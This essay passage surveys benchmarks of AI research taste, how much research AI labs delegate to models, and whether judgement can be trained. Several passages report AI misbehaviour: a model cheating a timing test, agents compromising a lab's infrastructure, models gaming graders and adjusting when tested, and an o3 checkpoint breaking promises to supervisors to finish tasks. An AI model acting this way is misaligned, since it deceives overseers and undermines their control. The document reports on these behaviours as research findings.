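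The proposal doesn't necessarily show worse taste, because people working on the same problem usually try different approaches. In machine learning systems, 28 per cent of the 2026 papers shared a problem with another paper, but only 4 per cent shared an approach. A student who matched the field on every part would be proposing what another group was about to publish, which few advisers would want.

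The models' results are the best reason to doubt that matching measures quality. Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025 and the oldest of the six, matched the most human ideas. Eleven reviewers rated a sample blind and gave its proposals an average of 22.5 out of 100, by far the lowest. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer ideas but averaged 46.9, close to the 49.5 for the human papers. Perhaps Llama's proposals were vaguer, since a vague problem statement matches more papers.

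Zhong and colleagues accept that matching a community doesn't make an idea good, but they still conclude that the low scores show a lack of taste, because the proposals that matched nothing also looked weaker to the reviewers. The unmatched proposals trailed comparable human papers by 26 points on expected success, while the matched ones trailed by 15, but both groups trailed by 11 in overall rating. The comparison also favours the published papers, whose authors had already tried their ideas and could drop the ones that failed. The reviewers judged 86 per cent of the proposals to be AI work, so blinding may not have protected the proposals from prejudice. IdeaTaste shows fairly convincingly that these models choose different work from the research community, but its evidence that they choose worse work is much weaker.

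### What experts prefer and what others cite

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) returns to expert preference as the right answer, but collects it more carefully. Ten AI safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 out of five. At first, their preferences agreed with other researchers' only 53 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues then had them discuss their disagreements in pairs. The benchmark includes only comparisons where a researcher felt strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

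This left 92 pairs, on which another researcher would agree an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time. If 19 models had guessed at random, the luckiest would probably have scored about the same. Fable 5 did show some sign of real ability, since its score rose from 48 per cent with little time to reason to 60 per cent with the most. It reached 69 per cent on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models often gave too much weight to how well each answered it and too little to whether the research was any good.

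A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Before the discussions, the researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each. *TASTE* also drops comparisons that produced no confident preference, which makes the test less like choosing a thesis topic, because a strange but promising question is likely to divide people.

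*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) tests whether models can identify the next step that a paper's authors recommended. Trehan and Chopra paired 80 such steps with plausible ones from similar papers and showed models each pair in both orders. Eight models, all since superseded, chose the recommended step both times in 45 to 67.5 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 25. In a small pilot, ten people who saw each pair in only one order chose it 61 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The recommended step was more similar to the project description in 80 per cent of pairs, so a program that only compared wording, without understanding the research, could have outscored every model.

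Research choices can be judged by citations without convening a panel. *TastyBench* counts a paper as a good choice if it gathers citations quickly. Leading models were bad at predicting which papers would do so, but *TastyBench* suggests that citations may be a flawed measure. A reader replying to *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a LessWrong post about the benchmark, asked whether a human researcher could score well on it either.

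Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, asked ten models to score 300 published papers from six disciplines. The correct score for each paper is a seven-part index. Citations make up 29.5 per cent of the index, journal prestige makes up 15.3 per cent, and 10.1 per cent depends on how many authors the paper has and how many countries they work in. A 1998 physics paper on cooling trapped atoms gets 79 out of 100 for breaking with earlier work, but only 14 for collaboration and 46 overall.

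Most of the models did better when they could look up citation counts and journals in a database, as expected, since these form part of the index they were scored against. The models' scores had almost no correlation with the index on the parts closest to taste, such as how new a paper's concepts are. Gao and colleagues did not have experts score the papers, so it is hard to say whether the models or the index was wrong.

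### A fair test for a student

Each standard can reward someone with poor judgement.

| What counts as a good choice | When the answer is available | A way to score well with poor judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Experts prefer the proposal | Within hours | Learn what the panel likes |
| The authors recommended it as a next step | At once | Pick the option that sounds most like the paper |
| Other researchers cite the work | After years | Join a large team in a busy field |
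| The field publishes something similar | After months | Propose what everyone is already doing |
| The finished work impresses experts | After weeks or months | Choose a safe question |

Advisers and funders mostly have to rely on expert preference because they must decide before the work is done. Expert preference is a reasonable way to stop a student from wasting a year, but it is a poor measure of taste if proposals predict results as weakly as they did in the execution study. Citations come too late to judge a student by, and they depend heavily on who the co-authors are. Scoring ideas by whether they match later papers would penalise a student who saw something the rest of the field had missed.

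The fairest of these tests is to carry out the work and have experts judge it blind, as Si and colleagues did. Unfashionable questions can score well, and people and models can compete on equal terms. To avoid favouring safe questions, the experts would have to grade what they learned from a result instead of whether the method worked. Kanke's experiments suggest that this is practical, since half of the sound experiments that missed their thresholds still gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis. Students and models would also need to be free to change course, because a good student would abandon a method that failed in the first week.

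Money is the main obstacle to testing this. Si and colleagues paid 20 dollars an hour plus a bonus of 600 dollars, or about 114,000 dollars for the 43 projects before computing and reviews. But an agent in *rTaste* could propose five small experiments and have another model run them for about 15 dollars. Kanke proposes giving agents and human researchers the same budget to divide among their own experiments and letting them revise their plans after the first results. With human experts as judges, this would be close to a fair comparison with a student.

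No one has yet compared models with good PhD students at judging which questions are worth pursuing. When the larger current models read a new paper and propose five experiments, about three are sound, valuable and new, which would be a respectable week's work for a student. The models haven't shown that they can tell which of the five matters most. We don't know whether a student could either, and experts are a weak standard because they agree on proposals little more often than chance. Companies seem cautious about relying on models to choose research questions. Kanke notes that METR found no evidence of agents setting the research agenda at any of four leading AI developers.

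## Which research decisions do AI laboratories leave to models?

The companies that build the leading models also use them to build the next ones. They know how well a model does on their own problems, and a bad decision about a large training run costs them a lot of money. The decisions they leave to models are therefore some evidence of what models can be trusted with, though companies also delegate for reasons that have little to do with ability.

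### Plenty of code, very little planning

Letting a model write a program is very different from letting it choose what to study. _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (Ho, 2026) proposes a scheme, modelled on a long-established system for classifying jobs, to track how far AI has taken over each kind of research work. It divides research into six phases: deciding what to work on (which includes setting a research agenda), designing studies and software, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results, and communicating them. An agent may do a single phase on request or lead a piece of work through several.

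OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses these phases to sort the text that coding agents produced for the company's researchers. The amount of text grew in every phase between January and August 2026. Most of it was code in January, and by August agents were also giving much more technical help and monitoring many more training runs. Some teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during the year and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what agents wrote.

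Counting text probably understates planning, since a program can run to thousands of lines while a decision to abandon a project fits in a sentence. But OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a similar pattern at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models, collected information on how the companies used agents, and set agents eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. Agents did significant engineering work at the companies. When progress was easy to verify, they completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at challenges that required strategic judgement.

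Kanke's remark that METR found no agents setting research agendas refers to this assessment, which METR made in February and March. Anthropic later estimated that Claude was leading very little of the company's research at that time, so there may not have been much for METR to find.

### What it means for Claude to lead

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" here means under human supervision, so a person may still have chosen the task and corrected Claude along the way.

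Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, and models can overrate work like their own. Kaddour and colleagues found that when copies of a model reviewed finished programs, they greatly overestimated how often the programs worked. Deciding who led a project is a different judgement, but it could be biased in a similar way. A constant bias wouldn't explain such a steep rise in six months, but the bias may have changed if the raters did.

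Claude's share can also rise without people leading any less work. If staff still lead 100 pieces of work and Claude leads another 35 that nobody would otherwise have had time for, Claude's share is 35 out of 135, or 26 per cent. That wouldn't mean Claude had taken over a quarter of the researchers' decisions.

Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). In June the figure was more than 80 per cent, according to the technology site The Decoder. Claude therefore writes nearly all the code but leads only about a quarter of the work, much like a student who programs everything an adviser specifies.

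Anthropic has also tested one kind of judgement directly, by asking whether Claude could choose a better next step than the researcher had at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The rise matters because small decisions like these make up most of a student's day. But researchers are most likely to choose badly at difficult moments, so Claude might do less well against the same people at ordinary ones.

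### Whether research goes faster

Google DeepMind made a more modest claim in October. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Google isn't necessarily less automated than Anthropic, because Anthropic measured how much of the code AI wrote, while Google measured how many changes involved a person. If an engineer tells an agent what to change and the agent writes all the code, Anthropic would count the code as written by AI, and Google would count the change as one that needed a person.

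Google also reported no significant speed-up in its progress. Its internal index of model capability had been rising at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, by then the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He did not claim that the process runs on its own, and he said that people would keep overseeing it (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026). Kavukcuoglu may have been drawing on newer results than the October report did, but he also had new products to promote, as Google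 had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic rose during the autumn. In August the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

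Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Even a doubling of speed wouldn't show that models were making the decisions. Suppose that agents take over a fraction $f$ of the hours in a project and do that part $s$ times as fast as people did. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

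$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}.$$

Suppose writing code took a fifth of a project's hours. If agents do only that work, ten times as fast, the project goes about 1.2 times as fast. Google could easily miss a gain that small in an index that was already rising. If agents take over 60 per cent of the hours at the same speed, the project goes 2.2 times as fast, and people may still make every important decision in the remaining 40 per cent. Those decisions would then take up 87 per cent of the project's time. OpenAI expects the same shift, and says the work that is hardest to automate will become the main bottleneck.

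It is also unclear how much overall AI progress speeds up when researchers work faster, because progress also depends on computing power. In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was observing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that the pace would double if researchers worked about five times as fast.

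### Could a model replace a junior researcher?

Anthropic surveyed 18 of its staff about Claude Mythos Preview for the model's April 2026 system card, which reports the company's tests of the model. *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on the card, reports that one of the 18 thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four more gave it a 50 per cent chance of doing so after three months of work on its harness. According to the notes, one of the model's main weaknesses compared with senior researchers is managing itself through week-long tasks. The card also gives examples of the model falling short of Anthropic's own scientists and engineers.

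The model's test scores would have suggested a more favourable answer. In one test, it sped up a language model's training program by an average of 52 times, compared with 34 for Claude Opus 4.6. In some runs it cheated by moving the computation outside the part that was timed, and Anthropic excluded those runs. Most of those surveyed seem to have judged the model as they would a junior researcher, who would be hard to employ if they were brilliant at speeding up programs but couldn't manage a week's work alone.

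Even if Anthropic had picked the 18 people at random, one "yes" would be compatible with anything from less than 1 per cent to about 27 per cent of the whole research staff agreeing. METR (2026) had criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February report on Opus 4.6 for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought the survey showed little, and accepted the report's conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research only because of other evidence.

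OpenAI chose a lower standard, an "automated research intern", and announced on 6 September that it had met it. OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is roughly a second-year student on Schwartz's scale. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

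OpenAI measured its agents' performance by having an AI classifier examine tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An intervention could be as small as someone changing their mind about a plot, but an adviser who had to step in on most days would not call a student independent. Some of the tasks were done by models older than those OpenAI had in September.

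By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. For example, three agents may spend a day trying versions of an idea that a good researcher would have dropped within a few hours.

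### Reasons other than ability

Cost influences what a laboratory delegates. At the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, its median researcher was using more than $600 of agent time a day in August, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Over 250 working days a year, that is at least $150,000 for the median researcher and $1.75 million for the heaviest users. OpenAI presumably pays less for its own models, so it can afford to delegate work that a university supervisor couldn't. High use inside a laboratory is therefore weaker evidence about the models than the same use by paying customers would be.

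An agent could write a research agenda for a few dollars, but carrying it out might occupy thousands of chips for weeks. The best models already choose experiments as well as experts do on small problems that can be scored quickly, so a company that keeps people in charge of the large ones may simply be trying to avoid an expensive mistake.

Someone also has to answer for these decisions. A laboratory's head may have to explain a release to directors, regulators or a court, and a model's recommendation would be a poor defence. OpenAI argues that whether to automate research further should depend on preserving human control and on democratic choices. A company that acted on this view would keep people in charge of its research agenda however good the models became.

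Security concerns can sharply reduce a laboratory's use of a model within a week, even if the model is as capable as before. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service used for training. On 7 August it found early signs that its new model Astra might have critical hacking abilities and confined the model to more secure environments. In the following week, the chip time used for training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. Researchers moved much of their work to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop.

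The companies also gain or lose from what people believe about their models. Anthropic published its 90 per cent figure in a filing for investors, who are likely to find a model attractive if it writes nearly all of its maker's code. False statements in such a filing carry legal risks, so the figure is probably accurate, but Anthropic chose which figures to feature. OpenAI publicly set a September 2026 deadline for building an AI research intern, then wrote the definition and made the measurements that showed it had succeeded.

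A company may also have reasons to play down its progress. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which the company meets if capabilities advance twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its filing, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in its assessment.

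Nearly all the public evidence on automated AI research comes from what companies choose to release, as CSET's *When AI Builds AI* noted in January. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor measurements such as its estimate of the share of research that Claude leads (26 per cent). The evaluators could sample the projects counted as Claude-led and find out who had the idea, who noticed the mistakes and who decided to stop.

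## Can judgement be trained, or does it need something models lack?

Laboratories that keep people in charge of their research agendas may just be waiting for better models. Some researchers doubt that such models will come soon, because they think the training that made models good at proofs can't teach them which questions to ask.

### The common answer and the unasked question

At a physics conference in Denver in March 2026, Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, said that language models generate "the consensus response to hard questions". He thinks physicists do their best work when they depart from the consensus, and he said AI was incapable of doing that. *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?* (Chua, 2026) reports that he also called asking good questions "100% our domain", at least so far.

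This is partly true. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, so it learns to rate common opinions as more likely than rare ones, and a good thesis question is one that hardly anyone has written down yet. But a model that predicts text well also learns the rare opinions, and it doesn't have to give the most likely answer. In October a Claude model's proof refuted two conjectures that most computer scientists in the field believed, so models can give answers that go against the consensus. However, people had already posed those questions, and a proof can convince sceptics in a way that an odd question can't.

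When models choose their own questions, they may share an answer that is neither the field's consensus nor especially good. The agents that Zhong and colleagues tested departed a long way from what researchers were doing, and reached only about 26 per cent of the human level even in matching the literature that researchers cited. Yet models can be very like one another. In *rTaste*, all eight sets of proposals from one paper began with the same check.

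Demis Hassabis made a different argument at Davos in January, saying that coming up with a question or hypothesis is "much much harder" than solving an existing conjecture, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. Someone trying to prove a statement knows what success would look like. A good conjecture has to be true, difficult and worth knowing, and a proof shows only that it is true.

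The two activities overlap more than this suggests. As Gowers pointed out, a proof often depends on finding a stronger statement that makes the argument work, which amounts to making a small conjecture. A model that proves hard theorems must already be fairly good at this. It also finds out quickly whether a small conjecture was useful, because the proof either goes through or doesn't, but it gets no comparable feedback on whether a whole research programme was worth starting.

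Neither man thinks the gap is permanent. Ginsberg predicted that AI might learn to ask good questions within a decade, as did Matthew Schwartz, who had argued against him in the same session. Hassabis said he didn't think it was impossible. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Hassabis also listed abilities that models still lacked, including learning from a few examples. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said at the same meeting that language models would never reach human-level intelligence. He thinks they can't predict the consequences of actions in the physical world, and so can't plan.

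### Training on answers that a program can check

The best argument that the gap is fundamental concerns how developers train models that have already learned to predict text. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this method suits mathematics and code because a program can check the answers.

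In a common version, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and a checker gives each correct attempt a reward of 1 and each wrong one a 0. The training program then works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's average and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The program adjusts the weights to make the successful texts more likely and the failed ones less likely, with limits on how far one round can move them. If all eight attempts fail, they all have the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

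The method therefore needs many attempts, some successes and a fast checker. A program that takes a second to check an answer can grade 86,400 attempts in a day. In the execution study, people took about 103 hours to carry out a single research idea, and researchers may need ten years to decide whether a question was worth asking. The outcome also depends on hundreds of decisions and a good deal of luck, so one reward at the end doesn't show which decisions were good. Developers can also reward individual steps, but then the grader has to recognise a good research step, which takes the same judgement they are trying to teach.

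### Pleasing the grader

Developers can replace the slow reward with a faster one, such as reviewers' ratings, but a model may then learn to raise the rating without doing better research. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described the same problem in 2016, in a program that learned to collect points in a boat-racing game instead of winning the race.

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings. At his lecture series in Toronto in November 2026, he and Geoffrey Hinton expressed the worry that training gives models an incentive to score highly rather than to help people, and that models are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano added that models can detect when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they predict the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine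 governments*).

Christiano began by calling the risk of AI taking control from people within three years "high" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). But the same habit would make a model useless as a research assistant long before it threatened a government. He thinks better graders and fixes for known tricks will help for the next few generations of models, though he gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

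There is now some direct evidence that reinforcement learning can produce this habit. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took copies of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a training run without safety training, and trained them further on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish some code.

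The early copy broke the promise 40 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the late copy the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the grader's influence had grown from 16 percentage points to 78. These copies weren't the o3 that OpenAI released, and this influence grew on only some of the tasks. Still, a research model could develop the same habit. If developers rewarded it for exciting reviewers, it could learn to write exciting proposals, which reviewers have already been shown to overrate.

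### Learning which ideas will work

Judgement could still be trained on past research, where even the outcomes that were slow to arrive are now known. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from published papers and asked which had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a program that searched the earlier literature. They tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one method was published after the model's knowledge cutoff.

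GPT-4.1 with the search program scored 51.9 per cent before the fine-tuning and 77 per cent afterwards. The model saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if it chose the right idea both times. A model that always chose the first idea would score zero, so some of the gain may come from learning to ignore the order.

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers in language processing and compared them with the system on 45 difficult pairs. Five researchers judged each pair, spending nine minutes each on average.

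| Who predicted | Correct out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 22 (48.9%) |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 (60.0%) |
| Fine-tuned system | 29 (64.4%) |

With so few pairs, the system's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50 to 77 per cent. The "best expert" row also overstates the experts' ability, because Wen and colleagues chose those experts by their scores on the same pairs. But the system had studied thousands of pairs with the answers, and the experts had no such practice. Without it, the model and the experts' majority vote both did about as well as chance. It would be interesting to know how well a good PhD student would do after a few weeks of the same training.

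Wen and colleagues tested whether the system relied on shortcuts by adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, which made little difference. They also had a language model suggest features that might give the answer away, such as more elaborate mathematics, and kept 289 of them. The system scored 81.3 per cent on average where the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5 per cent where it didn't, so it relied partly on surface features but also used other information.

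The hardest test used unpublished ideas from the execution study, which no model could have read about. The system got 21 of 33 pairs right, or 63.6 per cent. That is encouraging, but with so few pairs it could be luck. Each pair compared a new idea with an existing method, so a system that always favoured the existing method would also have done well if most of the new ideas failed.

A much smaller model can learn a similar skill. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a model with eight billion weights on most of a set of 11,488 pairs of ideas built from public leaderboards. It scored 77.1 per cent on the rest, while GPT-5 scored 61.1 per cent without the training. The training and test sets covered the same years, which makes the test easier than predicting later work, but Mule and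 colleagues report that the skill also carried over to newer leaderboards in other fields.

Both groups tried to make their models give reasons. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on its own explanations left it at about 48 per cent, no better than before. When Mule and colleagues used only reinforcement learning, their model learned to get the reward without proper reasoning. They had to show it examples of good arguments first, after which it reached 71.35 per cent, still below the version that just gave an answer. An adviser would want the reasons, since a prediction alone doesn't help a student improve the idea.

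### Citations as a teacher

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to train taste, which they defined by citations. They built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, and rewarded models for using the titles and abstracts to pick the paper with more citations. These are the results for a model with 30 billion weights.

| Test | Before training | After training |
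|---|---|---|
| Which paper gets more citations | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| The same, for papers published after the training data ended | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Which conference submission reviewers scored higher | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Citations in physics, after training only on computer science | 64.4% | 70.9% |

The physics result is the most impressive, because the model can't have got it by memorising what is fashionable in physics. The gains also held when Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same academic or on closely matched topics. But GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 per cent on the first test with no special training, so the 30-billion-weight model mostly caught up with a stronger model.

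Next they used a smaller version of this judge to train a second model to propose ideas. The second model read a paper and wrote several follow-up ideas. The judge compared every idea with every other, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Three other language models preferred the trained model's ideas to those of the untrained version 81.5 per cent of the time.

Tong and colleagues also repeated the training with a judge that had learned nothing from citations, and the resulting model's ideas still won 73 per cent of the time. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning to win over a language model, which didn't require citation data. Training the judge on citations did add something, and it added more on papers from later months, where the model's ideas won 83 per cent of the time with the citation-trained judge and 70.5 per cent with the other. Nobody carried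 out any of the ideas, so we don't know whether they were better or only more persuasive.

### Rewarding ideas that work

The obvious way to train judgement is to run the ideas and reward the ones that succeed. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turned hundreds of written ideas into code and ran them in parallel. They gave it two problems: improving a method for training a small model to do mathematics, and training a small language model from scratch in less time.

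In one experiment, models with fixed weights read the results of earlier ideas, then proposed either variations on the successes or something new. On the mathematics problem, this raised accuracy from 48.0 to 69.4 per cent. The best student in a Stanford graduate class that was assigned the same problem reached 68.8 per cent. On the other problem, the search cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human solution took 2.1. For the same number of ideas, the models did better when they used earlier results than when they didn't, so they did learn something from the outcomes. The models' best mathematics method came in an early round and owed a lot to carefully adjusting settings, which many students would also manage with hundreds of attempts.

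In the other experiment, Si and colleagues used the results as rewards to update the weights of a model that proposed ideas. The model's ideas improved on average, but its best idea didn't. On the second problem, versions of the same two simple changes made up 51 of its 128 ideas in the first round and 119 by the end. Its reasoning also became shorter, probably because elaborate ideas more often failed to run, and a failed run received no reward.

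This is a small example of Ginsberg's complaint, since training drove the model towards a common answer. But the reason is fairly ordinary, as training on the average result favours safe ideas. Suppose that one kind of idea always improves a result by 1 point, and another has a 1 in 200 chance of improving it by 100. The safe kind gains 1 point on average and the risky kind half a point, but a laboratory that could run 1,000 of the risky ideas would have a 99 per cent chance of at least one big success. Developers could reward the best idea in a group, or reward variety. The fix may not be easy, since Si and colleagues briefly tried penalising similar ideas and saw no clear gain, but the failure doesn't look inevitable.

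### From predicting results to choosing questions

Predicting which of two methods will perform better is part of judgement, and the experiments show fairly clearly that models can learn to do it. LeCun's objection looks weaker here than for robots, because a model can use text to partly predict the consequences of running a machine-learning experiment. But the models in these experiments did not have to come up with the goal or either of the ideas.

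A perfect forecaster could still be a poor scientist. If an experiment's chance of success is $p$, running it gives on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. At $p=0.5$ that is a whole bit, but at $p=0.99$ it is only 0.08. A student who used the forecaster to pick sure winners would learn very little. Choosing the most uncertain experiments wouldn't be enough either, since the result of a coin toss is uncertain and not worth a paper. The student also has to know which answers would change what people do next, and none of these training sets contains that.

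Kanke's agents illustrate the difference. They forecast the results of their own experiments better than the base rate did, but their rankings of those experiments were hardly better than the order in which they had written them down. Forecasting may not improve quickly either. If the trend in *TasteVal* continues, models would not close 90 per cent of the gap between a crude guess and the limit set by noise until October 2030.

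Published papers mostly leave out dead ends, so a forecaster trained on them learns from choices between reasonable options. If developers then reward another model for ideas the forecaster rates highly, that model will learn to produce ideas the forecaster overrates, which may be unlike anything in the papers.

### How students learn it

Students don't get the slow rewards in time either, since nobody finishes a doctorate knowing how the thesis will look in ten years. If each idea takes 103 hours and a student works 2,000 hours a year, the student could carry out fewer than 100 ideas in five years, even doing nothing else. By comparison, Wen and colleagues trained their model on 6,000 pairs.

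So students must acquire much of their judgement in other ways: by reading, watching what their adviser gets excited about, hearing objections in group meetings, and wasting a few months on a project that an older student could have warned them against. The adviser has seen how earlier projects turned out and can pass on the lessons without making the student wait.

*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies much the same method to models. One model judges research proposals, mostly in quantum research, using only what was known at the time of each proposal. A second model, the teacher, also sees the later evidence. If the first model gave a high mark for novelty because it accepted an unsupported claim, the teacher can rewrite the marking instructions to require better evidence. The weights don't change, and the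 method rejects any instruction that reveals the later results. Using old cases avoids the delay, although the outcomes of some may already be in a model's training data.

Fan and colleagues then adapted the judgements to seven researchers in quantum algorithms, using only 15 comparisons from each. Copying an adviser's preferences therefore seems to need few examples, at least once a model has learned general standards from many more. But the researchers had sharply different tastes and sometimes preferred opposite proposals from the same pair, so there is no single taste for a model to learn. A student who only copied an adviser's preferences would also repeat the adviser's mistakes.

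The comparison with students supports both sides a little. If people learn judgement from examples and criticism, there is no obvious reason a model couldn't. But a student seems to learn much more from a few failures than a model does, which fits Hassabis's point about learning from few examples. Human training may also teach less judgement than it appears to. Researchers whose early projects succeeded are the ones who become professors, and some of them were probably lucky. The experts in Wen's study had published 19 papers each on average, and their majority vote still did no better than chance.

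### What would change the picture

The claim that models lack something essential would be hard to defend if a model repeatedly chose questions that experts at first thought odd but that turned out better than the ones good PhD students chose. The model's questions would have to be listed in advance, and independent researchers would have to work on both sets.

The claim that judgement is trainable is harder to refute, because someone can always propose a better reward. A good first test would be to carry out ideas from Tong's trained model and its untrained version, then compare the results. If the trained model's ideas did no better, it would have learned little beyond what its judges like. That would be evidence against using citations as a reward, but not against training in general. The broader claim would start to look doubtful if models kept settling on a few safe ideas even when developers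 rewarded real results, variety and the best idea in each group.

Both tests could take less than ten years. A developer could train a model only on work published up to 2015, have it choose among the open questions of that year, and compare its choices with what researchers found over the next decade. The record would not cover questions that nobody pursued, so somebody would have to work on a sample of those.

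## What can a model learn after its training ends?

A developer can train a model on thousands of old experiments, but much of what a student learns applies only in one laboratory. Suppose a research group stars every reading it has not yet corrected for background light, while the rest of the field stars corrected readings. After hearing this once or twice, a new student reads the group's old notebooks correctly for years and still understands other people's papers.

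This rule was probably not in the training data, so a model has to learn it while working. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed, while Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was more optimistic. The rule can be kept in several places, but it can get lost in any of them.

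### Keeping the rule as text

The easiest way to teach a model a rule, such as one about starred readings in a data file, is to type it into the conversation. The model then retrieves the rule through attention. For each token it reads, it stores two lists of numbers, called a key and a value. Before it writes a new token, it compares its current position with every stored key and draws mostly on the values whose keys match best. When the model reaches a starred reading, the keys from the rule should match well.

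This kind of recall can be almost perfect. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025), a small model with full attention found a passkey hidden in 128,000 tokens of text, about the length of a novel, 99 per cent of the time, but found a long random identifier only 64 per cent of the time. Reading a text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons, and the stored keys and values take up a lot of memory. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with two billion weights needed more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory to answer a question about a text of 128,000 tokens. The model also loses the rule when the conversation ends.

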